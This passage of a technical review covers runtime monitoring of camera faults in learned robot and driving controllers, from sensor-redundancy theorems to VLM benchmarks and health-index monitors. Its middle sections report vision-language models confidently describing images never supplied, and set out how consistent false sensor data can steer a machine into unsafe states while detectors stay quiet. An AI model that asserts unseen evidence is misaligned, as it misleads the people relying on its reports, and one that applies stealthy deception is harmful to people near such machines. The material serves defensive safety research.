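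The rule applies to any set of 2k sensors, including sets that contain the only sensor measuring a particular quantity. For example, extra lidars would not have helped Apollo determine the colour of traffic lights.

However, a monitor has to determine only the quantities that safety depends on. A lane monitor, for example, can ignore how far the car has travelled along the road. Al-Eryani proves that the 2k condition has to hold only for those quantities. In the example network, this meant the monitor could tolerate two or three corrupted measurements instead of one, depending on how the safety limit was defined.

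### Common-cause faults

The 2k rule is based on the number of faulty sensors, but a single event can corrupt several at once. Suppose a car measures its lane position with three forward cameras, a lidar and a satellite receiver. With five sensors, it can correct any two faults. If low sun causes the same position error in all three cameras, a majority vote accepts the wrong position and rejects the lidar and the receiver. Shoukry and Tabuada point out that no method can guarantee a correct estimate once half or more of the sensors are corrupted.

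Common causes can easily account for most of the risk. In an invented example, each of three sensors is faulty 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Two or more are then faulty together 0.03 per cent of the time. If low sun also blinds all three 0.1 per cent of the time, it makes the vote fail more than three times as often as independent faults do.

The shared cause may also be in the software. If three cameras feed the same perception map, an unfamiliar road marking can produce the same error in all three, because the map learned from a single set of training data.

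The theorem still applies if engineers count causes instead of sensors. They can treat all the sensors that one event could disable as a single unit and require the system to stay observable after losing any two units. The car above has three units (cameras, lidar and receiver), so it can correct the errors from one event of any size. But if strong light can affect both the cameras and the lidar, as in the Apollo tests, they belong to the same unit. The car then has only two units, so it can detect that they disagree but can't tell which one is wrong.

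A sensor that an event cannot affect is more useful than several that it can. If the unaffected sensors alone make the state observable, it doesn't matter how many of the others fail. In Al-Eryani's network, three measurements that an attacker could not influence raised the tolerable number of corrupted measurements from two to six. *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems* (2026) likewise bases its detection method on sensors assumed to be secure. For a camera-based machine, that assumption needs a separate justification for each cause of error, such as sun, cold, vibration or a software update.

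### When no detector beats chance

When there is noise, normal and faulty operation seldom produce exactly the same record, so it is more useful to compare probabilities. *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* (Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic, 2022) describes a detector by its detection rate, which is the probability of an alarm when the sensor data are false, and its false-alarm rate, which is the probability of an alarm when the data are genuine. If a detector ignores the data and sounds an alarm at random 5 per cent of the time, both rates are 5 per cent. A detector beats chance if its detection rate is higher than its false-alarm rate.

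No detector can beat chance if every possible record is equally likely in both cases. If the probabilities differ slightly, the best possible detector has a slight advantage. Khazraei and colleagues measure the difference with the Kullback-Leibler divergence D, a standard quantity that is zero for identical probabilities and increases as they move apart. The detection rate can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most

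√(1 − e^(−D))

If D is 0.01, the detection rate can exceed the false alarm rate by at most 10 percentage points, so a detector with a 5 per cent false alarm rate catches at most 15 per cent of the cases. This limit holds for every algorithm that uses these readings, including neural networks.

They then ask when a machine can come to serious harm while D stays small. They consider a case where the camera view and other sensor readings are all false but consistent with each other and with normal operation. The controller responds to this apparent state, so nothing corrects the gap between it and the true state. In a linear system, the gap therefore follows the equation eₖ₊₁ = aeₖ from above.

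The theorem applies only to machines that diverge without control, such as a balancing pole. The gap can start too small to notice and grow to any size. If it grows by 10 per cent per step, a gap of one millimetre exceeds one metre after 73 steps. At 2 per cent per step, this takes 349 steps. A faster-diverging machine therefore leaves less time to discover the problem by other means.

The theorem also requires a controller that quickly brings the machine back to its target. When the gap first appears, it slightly disturbs the apparent state, which gives the detector its evidence. The controller removes this disturbance like any other deviation, so faster correction makes the false data harder to detect. The sum of the squared disturbances over time limits the total evidence. If the controller removes 20 per cent of the deviation per step, this sum is about a ninth of what it would be at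 2 per cent.

Khazraei and colleagues demonstrated this in a simulation where a learned controller balanced a pole using camera images and a speed sensor. The pole moved into the unsafe region while a standard detector's residual stayed near its normal level. Their conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a machine that does not meet them may still be vulnerable. They expect a machine that is stable without control to be better protected, but do not prove it.

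### What carries over to accidental faults

An accidental error is unlikely to fully meet these conditions. A camera that slips in its mount leaves the lidar readings unchanged, so the two sensors disagree. On a balancing pole, the error would also have to grow at exactly the pole's own rate to stay hidden. A constant bias doesn't grow, and its rows in the rank test, (1, 1) and (1.1, 1), are independent. Holding a pole at a constant tilt takes a steady push that shows up in the commands, though a steady wind could also explain the push.

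The machines most exposed to accidents are therefore not those most exposed to deliberate deception. Machines that diverge quickly are the easiest to deceive, but their motion helps reveal a constant bias. A car in its lane does not diverge, so a hidden error does not grow by itself, but the car's motion cannot reveal a constant bias.

The only evidence of such a bias appears while it develops. A camera knocked out of position between two frames produces a sudden jump in the readings that no real car could make. If the same bias develops slowly, it looks like a light crosswind. To see how much difference this makes, let random gusts move the car sideways by about one centimetre per step, and let the bias grow steadily to 0.3 metres. Even if the detector knows the statistics of the gusts and the exact course that the drift would take, its advantage over chance is limited as follows:

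| Time in which the bias grows to 0.3 m | Largest possible gap between detection rate and false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| One frame | 100 percentage points |
| 1 second | 99.9 |
| 10 seconds | 71 |
| 1 minute | 33 |
| 1 hour | 4 |

The car ends up 0.3 metres off centre in every row. After that the bias is constant, so further readings add no evidence. The calculation assumes the detector receives only the commands and the camera's position readings, and any camera noise would lower the figures further. Even unintentional slow drift can therefore be practically undetectable until the system gets another position measurement or someone recalibrates the camera.

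Al-Eryani notes that the overall risk can be calculated for random errors but not for deliberate ones. Accidental errors occur at some rate. If fleet records show how often cameras drift by more than a certain amount in a month, engineers can choose an inspection interval that keeps the risk acceptable, even though no onboard monitor would detect the drift.

### Nonlinear and learned systems

The rank test in its simple form applies to linear systems, but *A Satisfiability Modulo Theory Approach to Secure State Reconstruction* (Shoukry, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2015) proved the 2k rule for nonlinear systems too and applied it to a quadrotor drone. Tan and colleagues combined a result of this kind with their safety filter. Al-Eryani's proof places no conditions on the learned controller, because the monitor checks the machine's state, not the controller's reasoning.

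These results require a known formula for how each sensor's reading depends on the state. A camera has no such formula, so engineers can apply the theory only to the output of the perception map, using an error limit that a fault may invalidate.

An image also contains far more information than the position calculated from it. On a flat road, for example, a monitor that locates the horizon could detect a half-degree camera tilt even if the controller's position readings look normal.

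## Does the controller itself show that its input is bad?

A neural network computes thousands of numbers for every image but outputs only a few, such as a lane position or a movement command. Some of the other numbers might reveal a camera fault without an extra sensor. Researchers have looked for evidence in a network's confidence, internal features and successive plans, in disagreement between networks, and in the answers language-capable models give when asked about their camera view. The limits in the previous section apply to all these signals, because they are computed from the same inputs.

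### Why confidence can stay high

A network that chooses among options gives each one a score z and turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ))

If "go straight", "turn left" and "turn right" score 4, 1 and 1, their probabilities are about 91, 4.5 and 4.5 per cent. Because the probabilities always add up to 100 per cent, a network without a "cannot tell" option assigns all the probability to driving decisions, even if the image is black.

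Training raises the probability of the correct option for each training image. If none of those images is black or muddy, training does not determine how confident the network should be about one that is. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) makes this argument for vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. Their training never covers how to respond to a blank or unrelated image, so they answer as if they had inferred the image from the question.

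Good calibration does not solve the problem. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers given with 80 per cent confidence are correct 80 per cent of the time. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) reports that "going straight" is the correct answer to about 79 per cent of the questions about the car's next movement in DriveLM, a widely used set of driving questions. A model that ignored the image and always gave this answer with 79 per cent confidence would be calibrated on average, but wrong whenever the car turned.

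A model can also make up for missing visual information by using the wording of a question, earlier frames or proprioception. In the tests by Suh and colleagues, joint measurements kept a robot's commands fairly close to normal when the image from its wrist camera was black.

There is little direct evidence on how image damage affects confidence. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) measured how strongly models' scores supported the correct answer. As damage increased, support fell on questions the models had answered correctly with clean images and rose on questions they had got wrong. In both groups, the scores moved away from the original choice, which suggests that confidence often falls. But a model in operation has no clean copy of the image for comparison, and a low score may just mean the question is hard.

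### Answers without visual evidence

Xie and colleagues built DriveBench to test whether vision-language models base their driving answers on the images. They tested 12 models on 15 kinds of image damage, including crashed cameras, lost frames, overexposure, water splashes and objects on the lens. They also replaced the images with black ones. The table shows the accuracy of six models on questions about how another road user is moving. Each question had three options, so guessing would give an accuracy of about 33 per cent.

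| Model | Clean images | Black images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion parameters | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2-VL, 72 billion parameters | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% |

The first three models did about as well with no visual information. The questions name the camera and give the object's coordinates, and the smaller Qwen2-VL model could guess the answers from these. People answered 93 per cent of the questions correctly with clean images, so the images contained the answers. On questions about the car's own next movement, people's scores fell from 70 to 54 when the images were damaged, while GPT-4o's went from 45 to 44. A stable score can mean that the model made little use of the camera, as with the robots that had memorised where objects usually are.

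These models answered questions and did not drive, and most have since been replaced, but later tests found similar behaviour in newer models. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked models such as GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 about images that they had not attached. On average, the models described visual details without expressing doubt more than 60 per cent of the time. Asadi and colleagues call these descriptions mirages and note that a failed image upload can go unnoticed as a result. GPT-5.1 also scored lower when it was told that the image was missing and asked to guess than when the question implied that an image was there.

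Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026), in *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, added artificial fog, rain and snow to clear driving scenes and put the same yes-or-no questions to six small open models. On average, only 29 per cent of the answers changed, ranging from 13 per cent for Moondream to 39 per cent for PaliGemma. Some answers should stay the same in any weather, so these figures are not error rates. Moondream's accuracy was 80 per cent at night but 37 per cent on clear days, because the model tends to answer yes, and at night the correct answer to questions about headlights or slowing down is usually yes.

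Blur may affect answers even less than a missing image does. In *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026), the three stronger models lost 11 to 17 percentage points without an image but only 1 to 4 with a blurred one. They apparently needed the rough layout of the scene but few of its details.

de Curtò, Plasencia and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision–Language Control*, tested models that choose a driving action directly. The images showed a simulated road from above. When the researchers replaced 144 of these images with plain grey, with random noise or with nothing at all, Qwen2.5-VL-72B chose to stop all 432 times. That is a safe response, but it doesn't identify the fault, because the model also stopped in 57 of the 144 normal scenes.

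SmolVLM, a much smaller model, chose the same action as for the real road in 90 per cent of cases when it received a grey image, but in 10 per cent when it received no image. How the software handles a lost frame can therefore matter, because a grey or black placeholder may leave the model's behaviour unchanged where a missing image would change it.

### Asking the model about its view

Models can often recognise damage that their answers do not mention. When Xie and colleagues referred to the fault in the question, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 13 points for crashed cameras and 11 points for lost frames, and models more often replied that they could not tell. When asked to identify the problem, GPT-4o was right 57 per cent of the time for weather, 44 per cent for sensor faults and 29 per cent for water or objects on the lens. LLaVA-1.5 recognised motion blur in more than 70 per cent of cases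 but answered "going ahead" whatever the damage.

Newer models are much better at this. In *What Would Removing This Corruption Change?*, Sobolewski, Parashar and colleagues (2026) showed images of a simulated robot's workspace to two versions of GPT-5.6 and to Claude Opus 5, along with examples of each kind of disturbance, including blur, fog, poor light and a changed viewpoint. The stronger models were right more than 90 per cent of the time about whether a given disturbance was present.

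Models' answers also show more doubt if the answer format allows it. *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) allowed "abstain" as an answer. When given no images at all, Gemma-4-12B abstained on 2,884 of 2,991 questions that the images would have settled. A faulty camera, however, may still deliver a black or outdated image.

Training can teach a model to decline in those cases too. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* retrained ten models to distinguish the right image for a question from wrong ones. Before retraining, the models answered 45 to 88 per cent of questions with a blank or wrong image. Afterwards they answered 3 to 18 per cent, but they sometimes refused when the image was good. They no longer answered when the image was blank, and the questions they still answered wrongly had images that were wrong but of the right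 general kind. A frozen or late camera frame is also this kind of image, so it may be among the hardest faults for this method to detect.

### Disagreement between models

Engineers can run several networks on the same image and treat disagreement as a warning. Suppose network m reports the position

yₘ = Cx + b + nₘ

where b is an error that all the networks share and nₘ is the network's own error. The difference between two reports is n₁ − n₂, so b cancels out. If the camera has tilted, every network receives the same shifted image, and most of the resulting error belongs to b. Disagreement is more useful for unfamiliar images, to which separately trained networks may respond in different ways.

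Even then, the networks may fall back on the same default. In the 144 normal scenes tested by de Curtò and colleagues, MiniCPM-V-4.5 slowed down 142 times and went straight twice, while Qwen2.5-VL-72B slowed down only 37 times and never went straight, so the two agreed in at most 37 scenes. With grey images, both stopped every time. A monitor based on their disagreement would have rated the grey images as more trustworthy than the real ones.

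Disagreement can still help with difficult images from a working camera. De Curtò and colleagues had two models, Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3.5 9B, judge whether an obstacle ahead was dangerously close. Each model judged the original image and its mirror image, giving four votes per image. On 272 new images, the vote had a balanced accuracy of 95.4 per cent. This measure averages the share of hazards detected and the share of safe scenes recognised, so random guessing would average 50 per cent. Balanced accuracy rose to 97.3 per cent on the 82 per cent of images without a tie, and to 99.6 per cent on the 65 per cent with a unanimous vote. The researchers did not test the vote with camera faults.

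### Distance from familiar images

Between the image and the output, a network represents the image as a long list of numbers called features. A feature-distance test records these for many familiar images and calculates their mean μ and covariance Σ, which describes how much the features vary and which ones vary together. For a new image with features f, the test calculates the Mahalanobis distance:

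d = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

This measures deviations in units of normal variation. If the features are uncorrelated, a shift of 0.5 in a feature that normally varies by 0.1 counts as much as a shift of 5 in a feature that normally varies by 1.

Sobolewski and colleagues also tested the method on new disturbances. They left one disturbance out, modelled the features of normal images and of the remaining disturbances, and measured each image's distance from the nearest known group. On average, an image with the unknown disturbance was farther away than a familiar image in 88 per cent of random pairs. When they instead trained a classifier on labelled examples of every disturbance, its accuracy was about 99 per cent. The features came from SigLIP, a general-purpose image-and-text network, not from the robot's controller.

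The features that a vision network computes from an image can retain small traces of the camera. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) studied 47 such networks. For some of them, a simple classifier could tell from the features, with more than 80 per cent accuracy, how strongly an image had been compressed, sharpened or resized, although people often cannot see these differences. This sensitivity can also cause false alarms, since a harmless update to the camera's software may shift the features.

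An unusual image may barely raise the risk of failure. On a real robot arm controlled by a version of π0.5, Sobolewski and colleagues found that near-darkness raised the failure rate by 96 percentage points, fog by 56 and blur by 24. An extra object on the table also changes the image, but it raised the failure rate by only 4 points. The researchers therefore trained a model to estimate how much removing a given disturbance would reduce the risk of failure. In simulation, its estimates for single disturbances were off by about 10 points for OpenVLA, another vision-language-action model, and by 2 points for π0.5. Estimates from GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 were off by 21 to 41 points.

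Severe damage may also make a distance test less reliable. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which the features of CLIP, a network similar to SigLIP, varied less from image to image as damage increased. If the features of damaged images cluster near the centre of the normal ones, their distance could fall as the damage gets worse. The test also can't detect a frozen frame, because its features are the same as those of the normal image it repeats.

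### Information that does not reach the output

The controller's features may contain evidence of a fault even when its output looks normal. Researchers test ideas like this with a probe, a small classifier trained on a network's internal features.

Sobolewski and colleagues came closest to testing it for camera problems. They repeated their risk estimates with internal features from OpenVLA and π0.5 instead of SigLIP features. The average error for single disturbances rose from 9.5 to 10.4 points for OpenVLA and from 1.9 to 4.8 points for π0.5. These errors are still far below those of the language-capable models, so the controllers' features must contain much of the information about the disturbance. SigLIP's general-purpose features also separated the types of disturbance more clearly in a plot of OpenVLA's failed attempts. The result supports the optimistic reading for blur, fog, darkness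 and a changed viewpoint, but the study did not include black or frozen images.

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's features show that it is ignoring the image when it answers medical and other expert questions. They labelled an answer a mirage if the model gave nearly the same one without the image. A simple probe on the part of the network that processes language identified mirages with 72 per cent accuracy in one model and 61 per cent in another, where chance is 50 per cent. Probes that compared matched pairs of answers, one a mirage and one not, reached 92 and 77 per cent, but a working controller has no such pair to compare. Probes on the part that processes the image did not detect mirages. Features from this part may therefore reveal a damaged image, but probably not whether the model is relying on it.

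A controller does not necessarily act on information that a probe can find in its features. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) found that probes of the features of π0.5 and GR00T could almost perfectly identify the object a robot had been told to pick up, yet the robots often failed to select it. The paper studied instructions, not camera faults.

*ActProbe* (2026) reports that a controller's features mix the appearance of the scene with the robot's behaviour, so a probe trained on some tasks may work poorly on others.

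### Sentinel and the consistency of plans

Robot controllers that use action chunking often replan partway through a chunk, so successive plans overlap. On a smooth run, these plans should roughly match where they overlap. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes a monitor called Sentinel, which tests for this match with a check called STAC. At each step, STAC samples many possible plans from the controller and measures the statistical distance between the old and new plans over the period they share. It raises an alarm when this distance is unusually large compared with successful runs.

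For example, an arm might plan to move forward for four steps and then close its gripper for four. The camera freezes, and the arm carries out the first four steps. If the controller relies only on the image, it now produces the same plan again. Under the old plan, the arm would now close its gripper, but under the new one it would keep moving forward, so STAC could detect the conflict. If the arm had been farther from the object, it would have moved forward under both plans, and there would have been no conflict to detect. This fits the delay Suh and colleagues observed before commands under a frozen camera departed from normal ones. A constant bias in the camera can leave successive plans consistent throughout.

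Sentinel's other check uses a vision-language model to detect, from video of the task, when a robot is behaving consistently but making no progress. A frozen camera's video would show no progress, so this check could eventually raise an alarm. Agia tested Sentinel on tasks such as closing a box in simulation and tucking in a real chair, but grouped failures into erratic behaviour and lack of progress, without singling out camera faults.

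*RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes a later progress monitor that uses only the written instruction and the camera images. After training on 52 labelled runs, it identified the current phase of a task correctly 93 per cent of the time. It doesn't use joint measurements, so if the cameras fail, it has no independent evidence of the robot's movement.

### ReAP and the predicted result of an action

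A robot may look fine until it carries out a bad plan, so *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) estimates the risk both now and after the planned movement. A detector compresses the current image into a short list of features and scores the risk from 0 to 1. It learns from recorded runs, and nobody has to mark when a run went wrong. Every frame of a successful run has a target score of 0, and in a failed run the target rises steadily from 0 at the start to 1 at the end.

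A second network uses the current features and the planned actions to predict the features that will follow. The detector scores these predicted features the same way it scores a real image. ReAP raises an alarm if either the current or the predicted risk exceeds a threshold set using successful runs.

Liu and colleagues compared ReAP with STAC on its own and with SAFE, a classifier trained on the controller's internal features. The table gives balanced accuracy in detecting failed runs:

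| Controller and tasks | STAC | SAFE | ReAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated tasks | 57.8% | 86.9% | 86.5% |
| π0.5, simulated two-arm tasks | 55.4% | 66.8% | 78.5% |
| Fast-WAM, simulated two-arm tasks | 50.6% | 55.9% | 77.9% |
| π0.5, folding real cloth | 61.3% | 68.8% | 71.3% |
| π0.5, stacking real plates | 72.1% | 89.2% | 90.0% |
| π0.5, picking real cubes | 54.6% | 68.1% | 80.0% |

STAC was close to chance in simulation, so inconsistent plans alone were a poor sign of failure there. SAFE matched ReAP for π0 but not for the other controllers. Each real task had only 40 test runs, so small differences in those rows mean little. The failures came from ordinary runs, not injected camera faults, so a detector trained on them may not detect a cracked lens.

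The planned actions contributed to ReAP's result. In tests with OpenVLA, the prediction network on its own reached a balanced accuracy of 76 per cent. This fell to 67 per cent when Liu and colleagues gave it actions from a different run of the same task, and to 60 per cent when they retrained it without actions.

ReAP's predictions could in principle reveal a frozen camera. If the robot moves but the image does not change, the image features should differ from the prediction, giving a residual like the one in the opening section. ReAP does not use this difference as an alarm, and at present it would probably be a weak one. For OpenVLA, replacing the correct action with an unrelated one increased the prediction error by only 7 per cent. That test used predictions just one action ahead. Predicting further ahead might show a frozen image more clearly, but would also delay the alarm.

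## Can a separate monitor catch the fault in time?

The controller's own signals do not reliably reveal camera faults, so engineers often add a separate monitor to test whether the images or the machine's behaviour can be trusted. Some monitors check only the data stream. Others examine the picture or compare it with the machine's movement and readings from other sensors. Each kind misses some faults, and an alarm is useful only if it leaves enough time to act.

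### How much time is there?

ISO's vocabulary for car electronics calls the available time the fault-tolerant time interval. It is the shortest time between the start of a fault and a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism intervenes. A monitor is fast enough if

detection time + reaction time < fault-tolerant time interval

In the worked example of a lane-keeping loop, the wheels reached the line about 2.4 seconds after the image froze. According to Rubaiyat and colleagues, a driver takes about 1.8 seconds to react to a visual warning. That leaves the monitor about 0.6 seconds to detect the fault, or about 2 seconds if a backup controller can take over in 0.4 seconds. Steering back also takes time, so the real margins are smaller.

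The time available to catch a fault depends on the situation as well as the fault. Suppose glare suddenly hides a pedestrian 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour. With hard braking (8 metres per second squared), the car needs 12 metres to stop. It covers the other 18 metres in 1.3 seconds, so detection and reaction together can take no longer than that. *Accident Anticipation via Temporal Occurrence Prediction* (2025) gives a similar figure, about one second, for the typical time between the first sign of danger on the road and a collision. Dirt that has built up over an hour is easier to catch in time, because a monitor can raise the alarm long before a pedestrian appears.

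Action chunking can add further delay. *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), describes a setting in which the vision-language-action model π0 carries out 16 actions at 20 per second before it uses a new image. If the monitor can't interrupt these actions, the reaction may come up to 0.8 seconds late. Stopping isn't always safe, since a walking robot that freezes in mid-stride may fall.

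### What each kind of monitor can find

| Monitor | What it checks | Faults it can find | Faults it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-stream check | Frame numbers, timestamps, checksums, repeated pixels | Lost, late, cut-off and frozen frames | Dirt, glare, blur, misalignment |
| Image-based health estimate | Signs of damage in the picture | Dirt, fog, blur, darkness, noise | Frozen and late frames, small misalignments |
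| Reconstruction error | How well a network can rebuild the picture | Unfamiliar images | Frozen and late frames, damage that leaves the picture easy to rebuild |
| Motion consistency | Whether the picture changes as the machine moves | Frozen frames, sudden shifts | Faults while the machine stands still, constant delay at constant speed |
| Comparison with other sensors | Whether separate measurements agree | Misalignment, wrong distances | Errors that the sensors share, errors in things only the camera measures |

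Possenti and colleagues also match monitors to causes, recommending data checks for software faults, health estimates for damaged hardware and bad weather, and comparisons between sensors for calibration errors. They add that the monitor's observation time should suit the fault, since faults can be momentary, like a dropped frame, or lasting, like a cracked lens.

### Data-stream checks

A camera can label each frame with a number, a timestamp and a checksum, a short code calculated from the pixel data. A gap in the numbers indicates a lost frame, and a repeated number indicates an old frame. If the receiving computer calculates a different checksum, the data changed on the way. A 32-bit checksum misses a random change about once in 4.3 billion cases. These checks need no training and can detect a fault within a frame or two.

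Frame numbers and checksums cannot reveal a fault that occurs before the camera adds them. If the image sensor stalls but the electronics keep numbering frames, an old picture arrives with a new number and a correct checksum. Comparing the pixels of successive frames reveals the repetition, unless a later processing step alters each copy slightly.

An age limit for images should apply when the machine acts, not when the image arrives. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robot that needs 100 milliseconds to calculate a plan and then carries out one action every 20 milliseconds. The image is 100 milliseconds old at the first action, 120 at the second and 400 at the sixteenth, although the data stream looks normal throughout.

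A strict limit can stop a machine that could have continued. *ActFovea* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule that paused a simulated robot arm whenever its images were out of date. With a constant delay of three frames, the arm completed 76 per cent of its tasks without the rule and none with it, because the delay kept the arm paused.

### Aher's camera-health index

Aher developed a monitor in May 2026 that examines one image at a time for twelve kinds of degradation: fog, rain, snow, low light, motion blur, defocus, glare, vignetting (darkened corners), noise, wrong exposure, compression damage, and lens occlusion, which means that something covers part of the lens. A neural network estimates the severity s of each on a scale from 0 to 1. The monitor then combines the twelve estimates into one health score:

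H = (1 − s₁)^a₁ × (1 − s₂)^a₂ × … × (1 − s₁₂)^a₁₂

A score of 1 means a healthy image. The exponent a is larger for degradations Aher considers more dangerous, ranging from 1.84 for lens occlusion and 1.65 for glare down to 0.77 for vignetting and 0.76 for compression. At a severity of 0.2, lens occlusion gives a score of 0.8^1.84, or about 0.66, and vignetting gives 0.8^0.77, or about 0.84. The alarm threshold is 0.8, so only the occlusion triggers an alarm. If both occur together, the score is 0.66 × 0.84, or about 0.56, which is in the range Aher calls critical (below 0.6).

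Because the health score is calculated by multiplication, one bad value can lower it sharply even when the others are healthy. If a lens is almost completely covered (severity 0.9) and nothing else is wrong, the average of the twelve severities is only 0.075, but the health score drops to about 0.01.

Real driving images rarely come with severity labels, so Aher trained the network on artificial damage. A program added one or two degradations at random severities to clean road scenes from KITTI, a public driving dataset, and left some images unchanged. Since the program knew the severities, it could calculate the correct score for every image. The trained network's scores were off by 0.064 on average. This error measures how well the network reproduces the formula, but not whether the formula's exponents match the real danger.

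To find out whether the alarm comes early enough, Aher increased each degradation in steps of 0.1 and ran YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, on the same images. The detector counted as having failed when its accuracy score had dropped by 20 per cent. The lead is the severity at which the detector failed minus the severity at which the alarm went off:

| Degradation | Lead, in units of severity |
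|---|---|
| Compression | 0.9 |
| Snow | 0.7 |
| Fog | 0.5 |
| Lens occlusion | 0.5 |
| Rain | 0.3 |
| Low light | 0.3 |
| Motion blur | 0.1 |
| Mean | 0.47 |

The detector's own confidence correlated closely with its accuracy (0.90) but gave no lead. Three general-purpose image-quality measures also gave no lead. A feature-distance test, of the kind described in the previous section, gave a lead of 0.19.

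These leads are in units of severity, not seconds. If fog thickens steadily from severity 0 to 1 over ten minutes, a lead of 0.5 gives five minutes of warning. If mud covers most of the lens between two frames, the alarm comes in the same frame as the detector's failure. Measuring the lead in seconds requires recordings of how quickly real faults develop. *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) measures leads in seconds for driving hazards and counts every missed event as a lead of zero. A monitor that warns four seconds before half the events and misses the others therefore scores two seconds.

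The alarm also went off for the other five degradations (defocus, glare, vignetting, noise and wrong exposure), even though the detector never reached the failure threshold. Some of these alarms may still be useful, because blur that leaves cars recognisable can make a traffic sign unreadable. But the alarms show that the score measures the condition of the image, not a particular model's errors. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for monitors that detect unfamiliar images, because a model may handle an unfamiliar image well and fail on a familiar one.

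The longest lead partly results from an estimation error. A lead of 0.9 for compression is possible only if the alarm went off at a severity of 0.1 or less, where the formula gives a score of at least 0.92. The network must therefore have overestimated the damage. An oversensitive monitor gets a long lead in this test, so the lead should be reported with a false-alarm rate on clean images, which Aher does not give. *Accident Anticipation via Temporal Occurrence Prediction* describes a similar problem in accident anticipation, where earlier work reported warnings more than three seconds ahead because it had counted false alarms as early predictions.

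Aher also tried the monitor on DAWN, a set of real photographs taken in bad weather. Without further training, the monitor recognised fog, rain and snow with a balanced accuracy of 84.2 per cent. This is good evidence that training on artificial damage carries over to real weather, but it doesn't show that the health scores are right, because nobody had measured the true severity in those photographs.

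The twelve categories do not include misalignment, dead pixels, a wiper crossing the view, or sensor ageing. Because the monitor processes each frame separately, it can't detect a frozen picture or accumulate evidence of a slow change. The network is fast enough, since it can handle about 440 images a second on a powerful graphics card.

### Reconstruction error

A monitor can also look for unfamiliar images without a list of possible faults by using an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. Engineers train the autoencoder only on normal driving, so unusual images should be harder for it to rebuild. The monitor raises an alarm when the average squared difference between the original and the rebuilt image is too large.

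*DeepGuard* (2021) sets this threshold from the errors on normal images. For a false-alarm rate of 0.02, 98 per cent of those errors fall below the threshold. At 30 frames a second, this rate produces 36 false alarms a minute if every frame can trigger one.

*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) tested a monitor of this type, SelfOracle, on simulated cars. Two versions detected 77 and 72 per cent of upcoming misbehaviours, such as leaving the road, with false-positive rates of 11 and 10 per cent. Warning signs appeared up to six seconds ahead. The researchers caution that this may be partly because conditions on the test tracks worsened smoothly. Sudden faults, such as a lens cracked by a stone, give no such warning.

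The monitor is especially unreliable on simple images. An autoencoder's copies tend to lack fine detail, so a blurred image can be easier to rebuild than a sharp one, and a uniformly grey image may be easier still. Like the feature-distance test, the monitor can't detect a frozen frame. It also misses a slightly tilted view.

Monitors that check only the input may help little. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) compared several monitors by how many hazardous errors they prevented. In one test, two common types of classifier did no better than a monitor that raised alarms at random.

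### Motion and other sensors

When a car moves forward, fixed objects should move through the picture in a predictable way. *Ground-Fusion* (2024), a navigation system for wheeled robots, uses the robot's measured movement to predict where a point in the scene should appear in the next image. It compares this position with the observed one to filter out unreliable points. A single point in the wrong place may belong to a passing cyclist, but if nearly all the points are wrong, the camera is the more likely cause.

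Comparing the motion in the images with the car's own motion works well for detecting a frozen image. At 50 kilometres an hour and 30 frames a second, a car moves 46 centimetres between frames, so nearby parts of the road should shift visibly, but in a frozen image they stay still. A late image is harder to detect, because a delayed video from a car at constant speed shows the same motion as a live one. The difference appears only when the car brakes, accelerates or turns. If the car is standing still, there is no motion to compare.

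Once a misaligned camera has stopped slipping, the motion is almost normal, so engineers compare the camera's measurements with those of another sensor. The monitor needs a baseline for how much measurements from healthy sensors differ. *SLAM-based Integrity Monitoring Using GPS and Fish-eye Camera* (2019) records the normal spread of the satellite receiver's residuals and treats values outside it as faults. It then checks the camera by dividing the image into small regions and estimating how many points in each are outliers.

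Comparing two sensors is cheap if the machine already carries both. *TRIM* (2026), which describes a monitor for lidar-based object detection, notes that adding a sensor purely for monitoring isn't always cost-effective in production vehicles. Comparisons also miss errors that both sensors share.

### Overlapping cameras

A monitor can check cameras against one another if their views overlap. Sahu and colleagues, whose tests showed the damage brief camera disturbances can do, also built a detector called AD², which receives the current and previous images from a car's left, centre and right cameras. A network reduces each image to 64 numbers. One part then looks for inconsistencies between the three cameras, and another looks for them between the two moments. The detector outputs one of four labels: normal, blur, coloured strips, or false objects.

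AD² classified all 4,450 test samples correctly, and each check took 0.16 milliseconds. The test samples came from a different simulated route than the 11,210 training samples but had the same three disturbances, so the perfect score is weak evidence about how AD² would handle others, such as mud or condensation. Sahu and colleagues also tried an anomaly-detection method trained only on normal images. It could distinguish blurred images from normal ones, but not images with strips or false objects.

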